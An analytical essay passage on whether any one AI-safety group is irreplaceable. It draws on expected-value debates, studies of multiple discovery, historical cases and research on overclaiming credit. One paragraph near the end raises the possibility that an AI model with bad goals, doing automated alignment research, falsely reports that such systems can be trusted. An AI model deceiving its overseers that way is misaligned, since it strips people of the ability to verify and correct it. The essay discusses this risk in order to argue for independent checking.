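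Although a catastrophe is more probable when it could come about in many ways, having many ways to avert it makes it less probable that only one kind of work can. The necessity claim is true only if all its premises are, so its defenders can reasonably object to low probabilities for individual premises but not to multiplying them.

### Is a tiny chance enough?

Whether a small chance is worth paying for depends on what else the money could do. If a donor can save one life for every 5,000 dollars given to a good health charity, 10 million dollars will save 2,000 people. To do as well by reducing the risk that all 8 billion people die, the same money has to cut that risk by 1 in 4 million. A reduction of one in a billion would save only eight people in expectation, so the donor should choose the health charity. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 would save 80,000. The estimates in the dispute over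 Yudkowsky's chances fell on both sides of 1 in 4 million, so the order of magnitude was worth arguing about.

This calculation counts only people alive now. Also counting everyone who might live in the future makes the required chance far smaller. multifoliaterose thought the enormous benefits of success might justify friendly AI research despite its tiny chance of succeeding. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky reported meeting numerous people who went further. They argued that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best to support, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

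This argument has the same structure as Pascal's mugging. The fundraiser, like the stranger with magic powers, can make up for any weakness in the evidence by claiming that more lives are at stake. The argument also proves too much, since it works equally well for any rival project that might save the same future, including one with the opposite plan. For the same reason, one sceptic quoted in the discussion of conjunctive and disjunctive events rejected the claim that a project was worth supporting even with an "infinitesimal" chance of success.

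The journalist Dylan Matthews made a more practical objection. He didn't believe that anyone understands the risks well enough to tell whether an AI charity cuts the odds of doom by a number with more than a dozen zeros after the decimal point or one with several dozen. The difference matters because, if 10^54 future lives are at stake, cutting the odds by 1 in 10^17 saves an expected 10^37 lives, while cutting them by 1 in 10^65 saves far less than one. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), written in reply, accepts that the argument from tiny probabilities is very shaky, but adds that people worried about AI rarely use it and don't depend on it.

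A rule that ignores any chance below some threshold, such as one in a billion, gives different answers depending on how we describe the event. A 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century is the same as a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute, so a person following this rule would take precautions if the risk were stated per century but ignore it if it were stated per minute. A leverage penalty, which makes the prior fall as the number of lives rises, doesn't have this problem. Karnofsky proposed a different remedy, based on how reliable the estimate is.

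### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second, because three reviews are weak evidence of quality.

The website BeerAdvocate handled this by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at 3.66, the site's average score, so a very high score counted for little unless it came from many reviewers. The same method gives the first restaurant (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97 stars, and the second about 4.70.

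For charities, Karnofsky combined an estimate of how much good a project does with a prior based on how much good such projects usually do. Amodei worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is a weighted average of the two, and each gets less weight the more uncertain it is. In symbols, if the prior has mean m and variance v, and the estimate is x with error variance e, the adjusted value is

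(m/v + x/e) / (1/v + 1/e).

Standard deviation measures how widely values are spread. Suppose ordinary actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates a project's value at 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the adjusted value is only about 0.1.

Karnofsky then considered estimates so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. Such an estimate, X, has an error with a standard deviation of X, and the formula gives X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes 0.099, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001. Beyond a certain point, the larger the benefit claimed for a project on thin evidence, the less we should expect from it. By the same reasoning, a mugger who threatens to harm one person deserves more attention than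 one who threatens to harm billions.

Karnofsky's less formal objections apply especially well to groups that believe they are saving the world. A group might believe it can control the weather, and value trying so highly that nothing else seems worth its money. If somebody suggested that it had no such power, the group couldn't justify an expensive test, because the test would take money away from controlling the weather, even though this is when it would need the test most. Donors who simply follow the highest estimate also reward charities for hiding details that might lower it. Karnofsky said he had more confidence in these intuitions than in his formula.

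Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) connects the adjustment with the optimizer's curse, a related problem in which people who pick the best-looking of many options tend to pick one whose value they have overestimated. If 100 projects are equally good but the estimate of each has a random error, the highest estimate will typically be about two and a half standard deviations too high. A donor who hears from many groups and chooses the one with the most impressive claim will probably be disappointed, even if every group was honest and unbiased.

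GiveWell later worried that ordinary calculations still lead people to act on a shaky probability just as they would on a well-grounded one, even after they have allowed for all their doubts in estimating it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action.

### Does the adjustment rule out saving the world?

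In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply funded by MIRI, Kaas (2013) accepted that a high estimate can be too good to be true. In his example, a charity hopes to invent "metawidgets", which have a 50 per cent chance of being modestly useful, with a value of 1, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being extremely useful, with a value of 100. Otherwise they are worthless. A study then reports a value of 100. The study is right half the time and otherwise gives one of the three values at random, so it is four times as likely to report 100 if that is the true value. Before the study, the modest possibility contributed 50 times as much expected value as the extreme one. Afterwards it still contributes 12.5 times as much.

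But he argued that Karnofsky's method could turn the best projects to prevent extinction into bad investments only if the prior was extreme. In the bell curve that Karnofsky used, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10^22 times less likely than the average. Anyone who starts from that prior has practically ruled out a very good project before looking at it. Adjusting an estimate this way may also count the same doubts twice, because the person who made it may already have lowered it to allow for how rare good projects are.

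Kaas thought that experience contradicts such priors. Shulman had pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities that save lives in rich ones. A bell curve makes such exceptions almost impossible. Shulman also argued that the bell curve leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a long future, tracking asteroids was an immensely good investment. So if no charity can be that good, humanity has no long future, and we would have learned this merely by thinking about how charities usually perform.

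Karnofsky had noted that the bell curve could apply to the logarithm of a project's value, so that projects differ by multiples, and this makes a large difference. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and someone estimates that a project is a million times as good as the median one, with an error whose standard deviation is a factor of 1,000, the adjusted expected value is about 43 times the median. The adjustment cuts the estimate by more than 99.99 per cent, as Karnofsky would want. But the average project is worth about 14 times the median, because a few excellent ones raise the average, so this one is still about three times as good as average.

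Kaas worked out how strong the doubts have to be by treating a project as an all-or-nothing bet, in which the estimate is either right or worthless. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had estimated that research on AI risk saves eight existing lives per dollar. He compared this with international aid, which he took to save one life per 1,000 dollars. Aid can be expected to save more lives per dollar only if the chance that Salamon was right is below about 1 in 10,000.

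Ordinary doubts could erase this apparently comfortable margin. Kaas himself allowed that one could cut the estimate by a few orders of magnitude. If we divide it by 1,000 and give the result a 10 per cent chance of being right, the research saves 0.0008 lives per dollar, less than the 0.001 saved by aid. The estimate also came from the institute that stood to benefit, and Kaas acknowledged that organisations probably overestimate their own effectiveness. The case for the research was therefore uncertain if donors counted only existing lives, and it became overwhelming only if they also gave great weight to future generations.

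Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of doing at least X amount of good falls faster than X rises. If it doesn't, a Pascal's mugger can win by naming a larger number. Kaas answered that even a fast-falling prior can allow for excellent projects. In one of his examples, only one project in a million does as much good as is claimed for work on extinction. But nearly all the others would be obviously mediocre, so a donor could quickly rule them out and do very well without finding the single best project.

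Karnofsky and Kaas disagreed less than the title of Kaas's reply suggests. Karnofsky said he had always agreed that the adjustment doesn't defeat the case for charities working on existential risk. He thought a possible vast gain neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one. Kaas agreed that nobody has to support the first charity to name a large enough number, and that donors must also check that their money won't do harm. The adjustment is a strong objection to a project supported by only one rough calculation, but a project with several independent lines of evidence can withstand it.

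### Are the chances really tiny?

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with Pascal. In his view, a Pascal's wager requires a tiny probability as well as a large payoff. He thought people had started to use "Pascal's mugging" for the feeling of being mugged that some get from any high-stakes appeal, whatever the odds, which made him regret inventing the term. He also thought it bad reasoning to defend a project by saying that its chance of success can be as small as you like, because then no fact about the world could change your mind.

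Kaas described MIRI's position in the same way. Its leaders were not gambling on a tiny probability that their work would be relevant. They would have chosen a different strategy if they had thought that all their efforts were probably irrelevant. Any single dollar was unlikely to matter, but the same is true of medical research and political campaigns. A voter may have about a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging an American presidential election, but few people think this makes campaigning irrational.

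People who work on AI safety don't think the danger is improbable. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that some of them, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but still worth worrying about because of all the people who might live in the future. The paper compares a 10 per cent risk to the chance of getting free ice cream at a library that gives it away one day a week, when you can't remember which day, and nobody would call that chance infinitesimal.

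This answers the objection that the danger is far-fetched, but a high risk of catastrophe doesn't give any particular group a high chance of preventing it. Someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent may well think that almost nothing can help. Even on more hopeful assumptions, the group's chance is much smaller than the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent and each of 20 independent teams has a 10 per cent chance of removing it, the chance that a particular team succeeds while the other 19 fail is about 0.0135. That team's chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened is then 0.2 × 0.0135, or about 1 in 370.

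A 1 in 370 chance is about the chance of guessing a stranger's birthday, and far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. With 8 billion lives at stake, it would justify a very large budget, provided that the team was not also adding to the danger. But if all 20 teams claimed that humanity's survival depended on them, each would have only that 1 in 370 chance of being right.

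## If one group did not do the work, would someone else?

How much a team matters depends on how many others could do the same work, and the model of n teams took that number as given. Nobody can rerun history without a particular group to see what changes, but researchers have studied two kinds of event that come close: several people making the same discovery independently, and a leading scientist dying in mid-career.

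### Discoveries made more than once

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by several people at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel inventions between 1420 and 1901. Five men each had a claim to be the only inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have thought independently of running railways on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors both existed. They concluded that an invention is bound to come when its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. Edison's light bulb fits this pattern, since a history cited in *Progression of the Inevitable* names 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before he did.

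Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a research review in New Things Under the Sun, that we can't tell from a list like this how common duplication is. Nobody counted the inventions from those centuries that had only one inventor.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought those inventions were not really exceptions. His hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that only those made once need a special explanation. In the London Review of Books, John Hedley Brooke describes one of Merton's more plausible arguments, which is that scientists worry a great deal about being first, and this suggests they know others are close behind. On this view, a discovery looks unique only because its publication made everyone else stop. This may well be true of many discoveries, but it makes the hypothesis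 very hard to refute, because duplicated discoveries count as confirmation and any discovery made only once can be explained as one that others stopped pursuing.

Merton qualified the claim that discoveries are inevitable. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he noted that we usually hear about the people who solved a problem, not those who tried and failed. We therefore don't know how many scientists, of what ability, have to work on a problem to make a solution likely by a given date. If funders cut the number to one or two groups to avoid duplication, the discovery may stop being inevitable. He also thought that other people would eventually repeat a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them. A group can therefore be replaceable in principle even if nobody has assembled the people who would replace it.

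The psychologist Dean Simonton argued that chance alone could produce duplicate discoveries. If many people try to make a discovery and each has a small, independent chance of success, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is μ, the probability that exactly k people succeed is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. Lists of multiple discoveries fit an average of about one. At that average, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37 per cent chance that one person does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do, so the discovery is far from inevitable. If you make such a discovery, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody else would have.

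Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested these ideas on more than 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work instead of the old. By this measure, breakthroughs usually come in multiples, as Merton thought. But the numbers don't fit a Poisson distribution, because a few discoveries have very many discoverers. Such unevenness can make work less replaceable. If half of all ideas attract 1.9 successful discoverers on average and the other half attract 0.1, the overall average is still one, but the chance that nobody finds a randomly chosen idea rises from 37 to 53 per cent. The measure can also overcount multiples, since two papers can displace the same older work without having discovered the same thing.

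### How often do rivals finish the same work?

The cleanest count of duplicated discoveries comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Teams studying the same protein are looking for the same answer. They must upload their results to a public database before they publish, but the database keeps each result hidden, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. These races involved about 5 per cent of all projects. In each one, the losing team had already made the discovery, so it would have been made without the winner.

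The true share of replaceable projects must be higher than 5 per cent, because the count leaves out teams that would have finished a year or two later and teams that never started because they heard that somebody was ahead. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had already begun their experiments when a rival published. These teams tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. Their near-duplicate projects became different papers, which gives some support to Merton's view that publication hides duplicates.

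Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a team was to be beaten to publication by another team after submitting a paper. Their average guess was 27 per cent, but the real figure was about 3 per cent. These scientists therefore greatly overestimated how replaceable they were over a period of months.

Other counts are also low. Clancy describes a 1966 survey in which 1.2 per cent of scientists reported that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected at most 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

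Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. But this estimate treats all ideas alike, whereas researchers concentrate on the ones that look important. The most popular group of similar proteins in the database has almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the annual chance for an important idea is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main ideas of science have plenty of backup, but the details have little. The fragile discoveries are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few people were looking for them.

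Wars offer another test, since they can cut scientists off from one another for years. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year, which suggests that they were working on different things rather than making the same discoveries separately. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that scientists there had done a lot of work on such problems. But the influx of Soviet ideas had rather little effect on the overall output of American mathematics. Perhaps the Americans had already found the most important ideas themselves or heard about them.

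### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists had survived.

After famous scientists died, their former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the field than expected, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The co-authors had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The extra papers came mainly from people who had worked in other fields. These papers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited.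 It seems more likely that outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous expert than because the expert controlled grants or journals.

Some people who could do the work may be staying away because one group already dominates the subject, so a lack of competitors does not prove that the world needs that group.

But the study doesn't show that the newcomers replaced what was lost. Azoulay and colleagues left the dead scientists' own papers out of the counts, so the 5 per cent rise doesn't allow for the papers those scientists would have written. The newcomers also took the fields in new directions. That may be good for science, but a necessity claim is usually about a particular piece of work, and counting papers can't show whether anybody finished it. American medical schools also had a large reserve of researchers, more than 200,000 by 2015. Azoulay and colleagues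 warn against applying their results to subjects organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny. MIRI's early research looked more like pure mathematics than like biomedicine.

### Discoveries that nobody repeated

Counting duplicates can't distinguish a discovery that nobody else would have made from one that rivals were pursuing but abandoned when it was published, because neither leaves a duplicate to count. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024), a LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth asked readers which discoveries nobody else had been close to making. He suggested Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. The closest work to Shannon's that Wentworth knew of was 20 years older and contained none of Shannon's core ideas.

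Readers soon disputed the list. One quoted Einstein, who wrote that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905". That reader thought general relativity was a much better example, because the only people who came close were arguably following Einstein's work. Another doubted that a long gap before a discovery proves much, since Shannon and Einstein may have been so well connected that their nearest rivals never had time to publish.

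Lost discoveries are better evidence, because the first discoverer couldn't discourage or help anybody else. Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and other scientists later rediscovered them. Hardly anyone noticed Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity until several people rediscovered them decades later. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and there seems to have been little direct progress on his ideas about algebra until his papers appeared in 1846. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept his method of making lenses secret, and many years passed before other people could easily get microscopes as powerful as his. Replacements did come, but often took decades. Even this evidence is biased, since we only know about lost discoveries that somebody eventually found.

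Some gaps are far longer. One reader cited a history of Chinese cosmology according to which only the Greeks discovered that the Earth is round, in Athens in the fourth century BC, and everybody else learned it indirectly from them. The idea gained influence in China only about two thousand years later, when scholars translated Western books.

Another reader nominated logical induction, MIRI's method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reader had expected such a method to be impossible, and thought nobody else had been close to finding one before MIRI's Scott Garrabrant did. If that is right, MIRI has done at least one thing that others would not soon have done. But to show that survival depends on logical induction, MIRI would also have to show that safe AI is impossible without it.

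### When there is a deadline

In most of science, losing a discoverer delays the discovery. People can usually live with the delay, though it leaves them poorer. One reader of Wentworth's post guessed that a world a few years behind ours in everything would be 5 to 10 per cent poorer. But if a catastrophe is coming on a particular date, a replacement who makes the discovery a year too late can't prevent it.

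Suppose a group abandons some essential work, and each year there is a fixed chance that someone else will finish it. The table shows the probability that the work is still undone after a given time.

| Annual chance that someone else finishes the work | Undone after 2 years | Undone after 5 years | Undone after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95% | 88% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 12% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 0.1% |

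If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone else will do the work, it will probably be done within 20 years. But if the danger is only five years away, it will probably arrive before the work is done. People who disagree about whether a group is replaceable often have different deadlines in mind.

The annual chance isn't fixed, though. An approaching danger attracts more people to work on it, as Shulman expected with AI, so the later years may count for much more than the early ones. The group may also be wrong about the date, or about whether there is a race at all.

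### The race against a German bomb

The scientists who started the American atomic bomb project had good reason to believe they were in a race. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia. Many of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, some of them refugees, feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

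The German programme never came close to building a bomb, so Hitler would not have had one even if the Manhattan Project had never existed. In 1942 the German army gave up control of the research because it didn't expect a weapon in time to affect the war, and the work continued on a small scale. German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the first American test.

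Nobody outside Germany could have known this in 1939. By early 1944, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was small, and that November an American mission found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed it. The Manhattan Project carried on at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. By then some of them had other reasons to continue, such as ending the war with Japan.

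Starting the project may still have been right, because even a one in ten chance of a nuclear-armed Hitler could have justified an enormous effort. That justification no longer held once the chance fell to almost nothing. The project also added to the danger it was meant to prevent. It showed every other government that a bomb was possible, Soviet spies stole its designs, and the risk of nuclear war has remained ever since.

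### Two Soviet officers

Sometimes a single person does seem to have prevented a global disaster. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him down.

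Historians have reasons to be cautious about the popular claim that Arkhipov saved the world. Orlov told his story publicly only decades later, and the captain of another submarine on the same mission disputed it. Arkhipov himself recalled that the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired their guns. Even if he stopped the captain from giving the final order, nobody knows whether one torpedo would have led to a full nuclear war.

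On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computers indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for confirmation from ground radar, which would have shown nothing. The Russian government later insisted that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, although it had an interest in saying so. Petrov thought his colleagues, who unlike him had only military training, would have passed on the warning.

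His decision was still extremely important. Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting an attack had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a war that killed a billion people. He then saved 20 million lives in expectation by calling it a false alarm, even though very likely nobody would have died if he had reported an attack.

Both men could see at the time that a great deal might depend on them, but neither they nor anyone else could have predicted it a year earlier. Their cases show that one person can matter enormously, but they give little support to a group's expectation that it will be decisive in a crisis years ahead. They are better evidence for putting sensible people in many positions where a crisis might occur.

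### The search for large asteroids

The search for asteroids more than a kilometre across was necessary, but no team had to do it alone. In the early 1990s astronomers had found only a small fraction of these asteroids, and any of the rest could have been heading for Earth. After the US Congress set a goal of finding 90 per cent of them, a survey run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory made most of the discoveries for several years, until the University of Arizona's Catalina Sky Survey overtook it. Other teams in Arizona, California and Hawaii found more. In 2011 NASA announced that astronomers had passed the goal, having found about 911 of an estimated 981, and that none of the known ones would threaten Earth in the next century.

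If any one of these telescopes had closed, the others would have taken somewhat longer to complete the search. NASA would have been harder to replace because it paid for most of the work. So a donor or politician who wanted to know what the search depended on should have looked at its budget rather than at the astronomers.

Anyone could have worked this out at the time, and estimated how much work remained, because the teams published what they found. If nine out of ten large asteroids that a telescope detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue probably contains about 90 per cent of all large asteroids. This estimate is possible because telescopes keep detecting known asteroids. Scientists mostly stop looking for an idea once it has been published, so nobody can estimate as precisely how many ideas are still missing.

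### Who else works on making AI safe?

In 2010, Yudkowsky told his critics that practically nobody else was working on his problems. The subject was fragile by Clancy's reasoning, because few people thought it would matter, and so there were few people who might have done the work instead.

The field is much larger now. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and the rest on subjects such as policy. They work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and dozens of charities. Such counts depend heavily on whom one includes. Even so, a group that claims today that nobody else will do the work needs a much stronger justification than the Singularity Institute needed.

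Even with 600 technical researchers in total, some areas can have too few, because the researchers work on different things. Some try to understand what happens inside an AI system. Others develop ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, or try to make sure that a system can't cause harm even if it tries to. A few still work on theory of the kind MIRI used to do. If a safe AI requires all of this work, and not just one successful approach, losing the smallest group might do the most damage.

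Researchers don't know whether a safe AI requires all of this work, and few seem confident that the present effort is enough. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed more than 100 people who work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. Most did not think current research was on track to solve the problem before AI reached human level. People who doubt that the whole field will succeed are unlikely to think one project in it will succeed alone. They could still believe that success depends on work almost nobody is doing.

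The fewer people share a group's approach, the easier it is for the group to show that nobody else would do the work. But if hundreds of informed researchers have considered the approach and chosen something else, that is some evidence that it won't succeed. In 2010 the Singularity Institute could reply that hardly anyone had considered the problem at all, but groups working on alignment can't say that any more.

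AI may soon do much of this research itself. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would try to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, but it disbanded the team the next year. AI systems already help to build their successors. If they can do safety research too, a company could replace a missing research group by running more copies of a model. That would make most human groups less necessary and access to the best models and enough computers more important.

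A thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so they are more like a single very fast team than a thousand independent researchers. The research is also supposed to establish whether systems like these can be trusted, and a model with bad goals might report that they can. Somebody therefore has to check the results by a method that doesn't rely on the model's honesty. The people who can do that may become harder to replace, even as automation makes everyone else in the field more replaceable, and they will have to be ready before the automated research begins to matter.

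## How far do people overrate the importance of their own work?

The people who know a project best usually work on it, so outsiders who want to know whether it is replaceable often have to ask its staff. Since the 1970s, psychologists have added up the shares of credit that people claim for joint work, and the total is usually more than 100%. They haven't tested how accurate people are when they claim to be saving the world.

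### Shares of joint work

In a 1979 study, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked the husband and wife in 37 married couples what share they each did of household jobs such as making breakfast and shopping. If both partners judge correctly, their shares add up to 100 per cent. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) gives the average total as about 103 per cent. Husbands and wives also claimed too much of the blame for starting arguments and messing up the house, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. People are always present for their own work but often absent for their partner's, so they remember more of their own.

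Scientists also tend to overrate their share of joint work. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, surveyed 197 people who had written journal articles with at least two co-authors. They asked some what percentage of the work they had done, and asked the others to consider each co-author's contribution first. To compare papers with different numbers of authors, they multiplied each claim by the number of authors, so a claim to 30 per cent of a four-author paper counts as 120 per cent. The average was 140 per cent among people asked only about their own share and 123 per cent among those who first considered their co-authors.

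Schroeder treats the 140 per cent as a total that should have been 100, but Caruso and colleagues warned against this. First and second authors, who tend to do more of the work, were over four times as likely to reply as fourth authors, so the average could exceed 100 per cent even if everyone was accurate. Adding up the average claims for each author position is fairer. Among people who thought only about themselves, first authors claimed 60 per cent, second authors 38 and third authors 30, which makes 128 per cent before counting any fourth authors. Among those who considered their co-authors, the same sum is 114 per cent. If the people who replied were typical of authors in their position, those who thought only about themselves overrated their shares by at least a quarter.

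Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016), in *Many hands make overlooked work*, predicted that people in larger groups would over-claim more because they have more colleagues to overlook. One of their studies covered 699 business students, according to Medical Xpress (2016). In study groups of eight or more, the members' claims added up to over 140 per cent of the work. Some students first listed the other members' names without estimating anyone's share, and this alone reduced their claims.

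These students were already in large or small groups, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago museum to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip as often as possible in a minute while a device counted the squeezes. The shares that members claimed added up to 104 per cent on average in teams of three and 114 per cent in teams of six. In teams of six whose members rated only themselves, the total was 123 per cent, so the average member claimed about 20 per cent of the squeezes instead of 17. Few people's self-esteem depends on squeezing a handgrip, which again suggests that they were overlooking others rather than boasting.

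People also forget contributors at the edge of a group. In one experiment, when three people did a task together, their claims of credit added up to about 110 per cent, but the claims of two people and their manager added up to 120 per cent. A research group depends on many such contributors, including its funders, its critics and those whose earlier results it uses.

### Countries, real and invented

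People exaggerate much more when they judge their countries. Zaromb, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *We Made History*, asked 6,185 students in 35 countries to rate their country's contribution to world history from 0 to 100 per cent. The average answers ranged from 11 per cent in Switzerland to 61 per cent in Russia. The averages added up to 1,156 per cent, or 33 per cent per country, although these countries are fewer than a fifth of the world's.

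It isn't clear how much of this is national vanity. The blog post *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* points out that the question was vague, that students could not answer "don't know", and that nobody knows the correct figures. Students may also have been estimating how different history would have been without their country, rather than its share of a fixed total. Those estimates can properly add up to more than 100 per cent, just as three asteroid teams can each claim to have saved everyone if all three were necessary.

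A survey about the Second World War avoided some of these problems. *Nationalism as a Roadblock to a Transnational, Global World* (Roediger and Jäggi, 2024) reports that when people in eight Allied countries said how much of the credit for winning the war their own country deserved, their claims added up to 309 per cent. When they had to divide 100 per cent among all the countries, their claims for their own still added up to 191 per cent. People from elsewhere gave the same eight countries a total of 86 per cent, less than half as much.

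People can overrate a place's importance without feeling any patriotism towards it. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes an experiment in which Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues asked people how much of the history of an invented country, "Oloram", was due to one of its territories, Adivigan. With no other information, the sensible answer is an equal share. When told that there were five territories, people gave Adivigan 23 per cent instead of 20. But with 50 territories, they gave it 12 per cent instead of 2, although the instructions reminded them that all the shares should add up to 100.

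In another version with five territories, people who rated only Adivigan gave it 39 per cent, while people who rated all five gave each 20 per cent. Reading about Adivigan's banks and rare trees also raised the share people gave it. With 20 territories, they gave it 36 per cent, compared with 14 per cent from people who read almost nothing about it.

Nobody in these experiments came from Adivigan, so a donor who doesn't belong to a research group could make the same mistake about it. Someone who reads a great deal about one group's work, and knows only that "other people" also work on the problem, will probably overrate the group even if its members are modest. Considering the others one by one works better than a general reminder that they exist, which doesn't seem to help much. Nearly 4,000 Americans estimated their home state's share of the country's history, and on average they claimed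 18 per cent, nine times an equal share. The question included a reminder that there are 50 states and that the shares should total 100 per cent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Americans Exaggerate Their Home State's Role in Building the Nation*. *Collective Narcissism* (2018) reports that answering questions about American history first didn't lower their estimates either.

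### Why people don't correct for it

Telling people about a bias may not help, because they tend to think it affects other people. Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading how a bias could have produced such ratings.

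In 2021 Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues published repeats of two of the original studies, with nearly a thousand people in all, and again found that people thought themselves less biased than others. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from this error. Richard West and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who scored higher on tests of thinking ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's.

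Some people are less biased than average, and the members of a group that has studied bias for years may be among them. But their confidence that they have allowed for their own bias is poor evidence that they have, because people who haven't are usually just as confident.

### Do these findings apply to research groups?

The experiments explain modest exaggerations better than enormous ones. The scientists overrated their shares by perhaps a quarter, and people in the war survey roughly doubled their countries' shares. A team that is certain it is decisive, when the chance is 1 in 1,000, has overrated itself a thousandfold. If groups make errors that large, something else must contribute, such as a mistaken argument or how people come to join the group.

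The experiments also measure how people judge each person's share of a finished job, whereas a necessity claim is a forecast of what would happen if one group stopped. People can overestimate their share of the work and still underestimate how hard they would be to replace. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey, for example, thought scientists like themselves were much more replaceable over a few months than they were.

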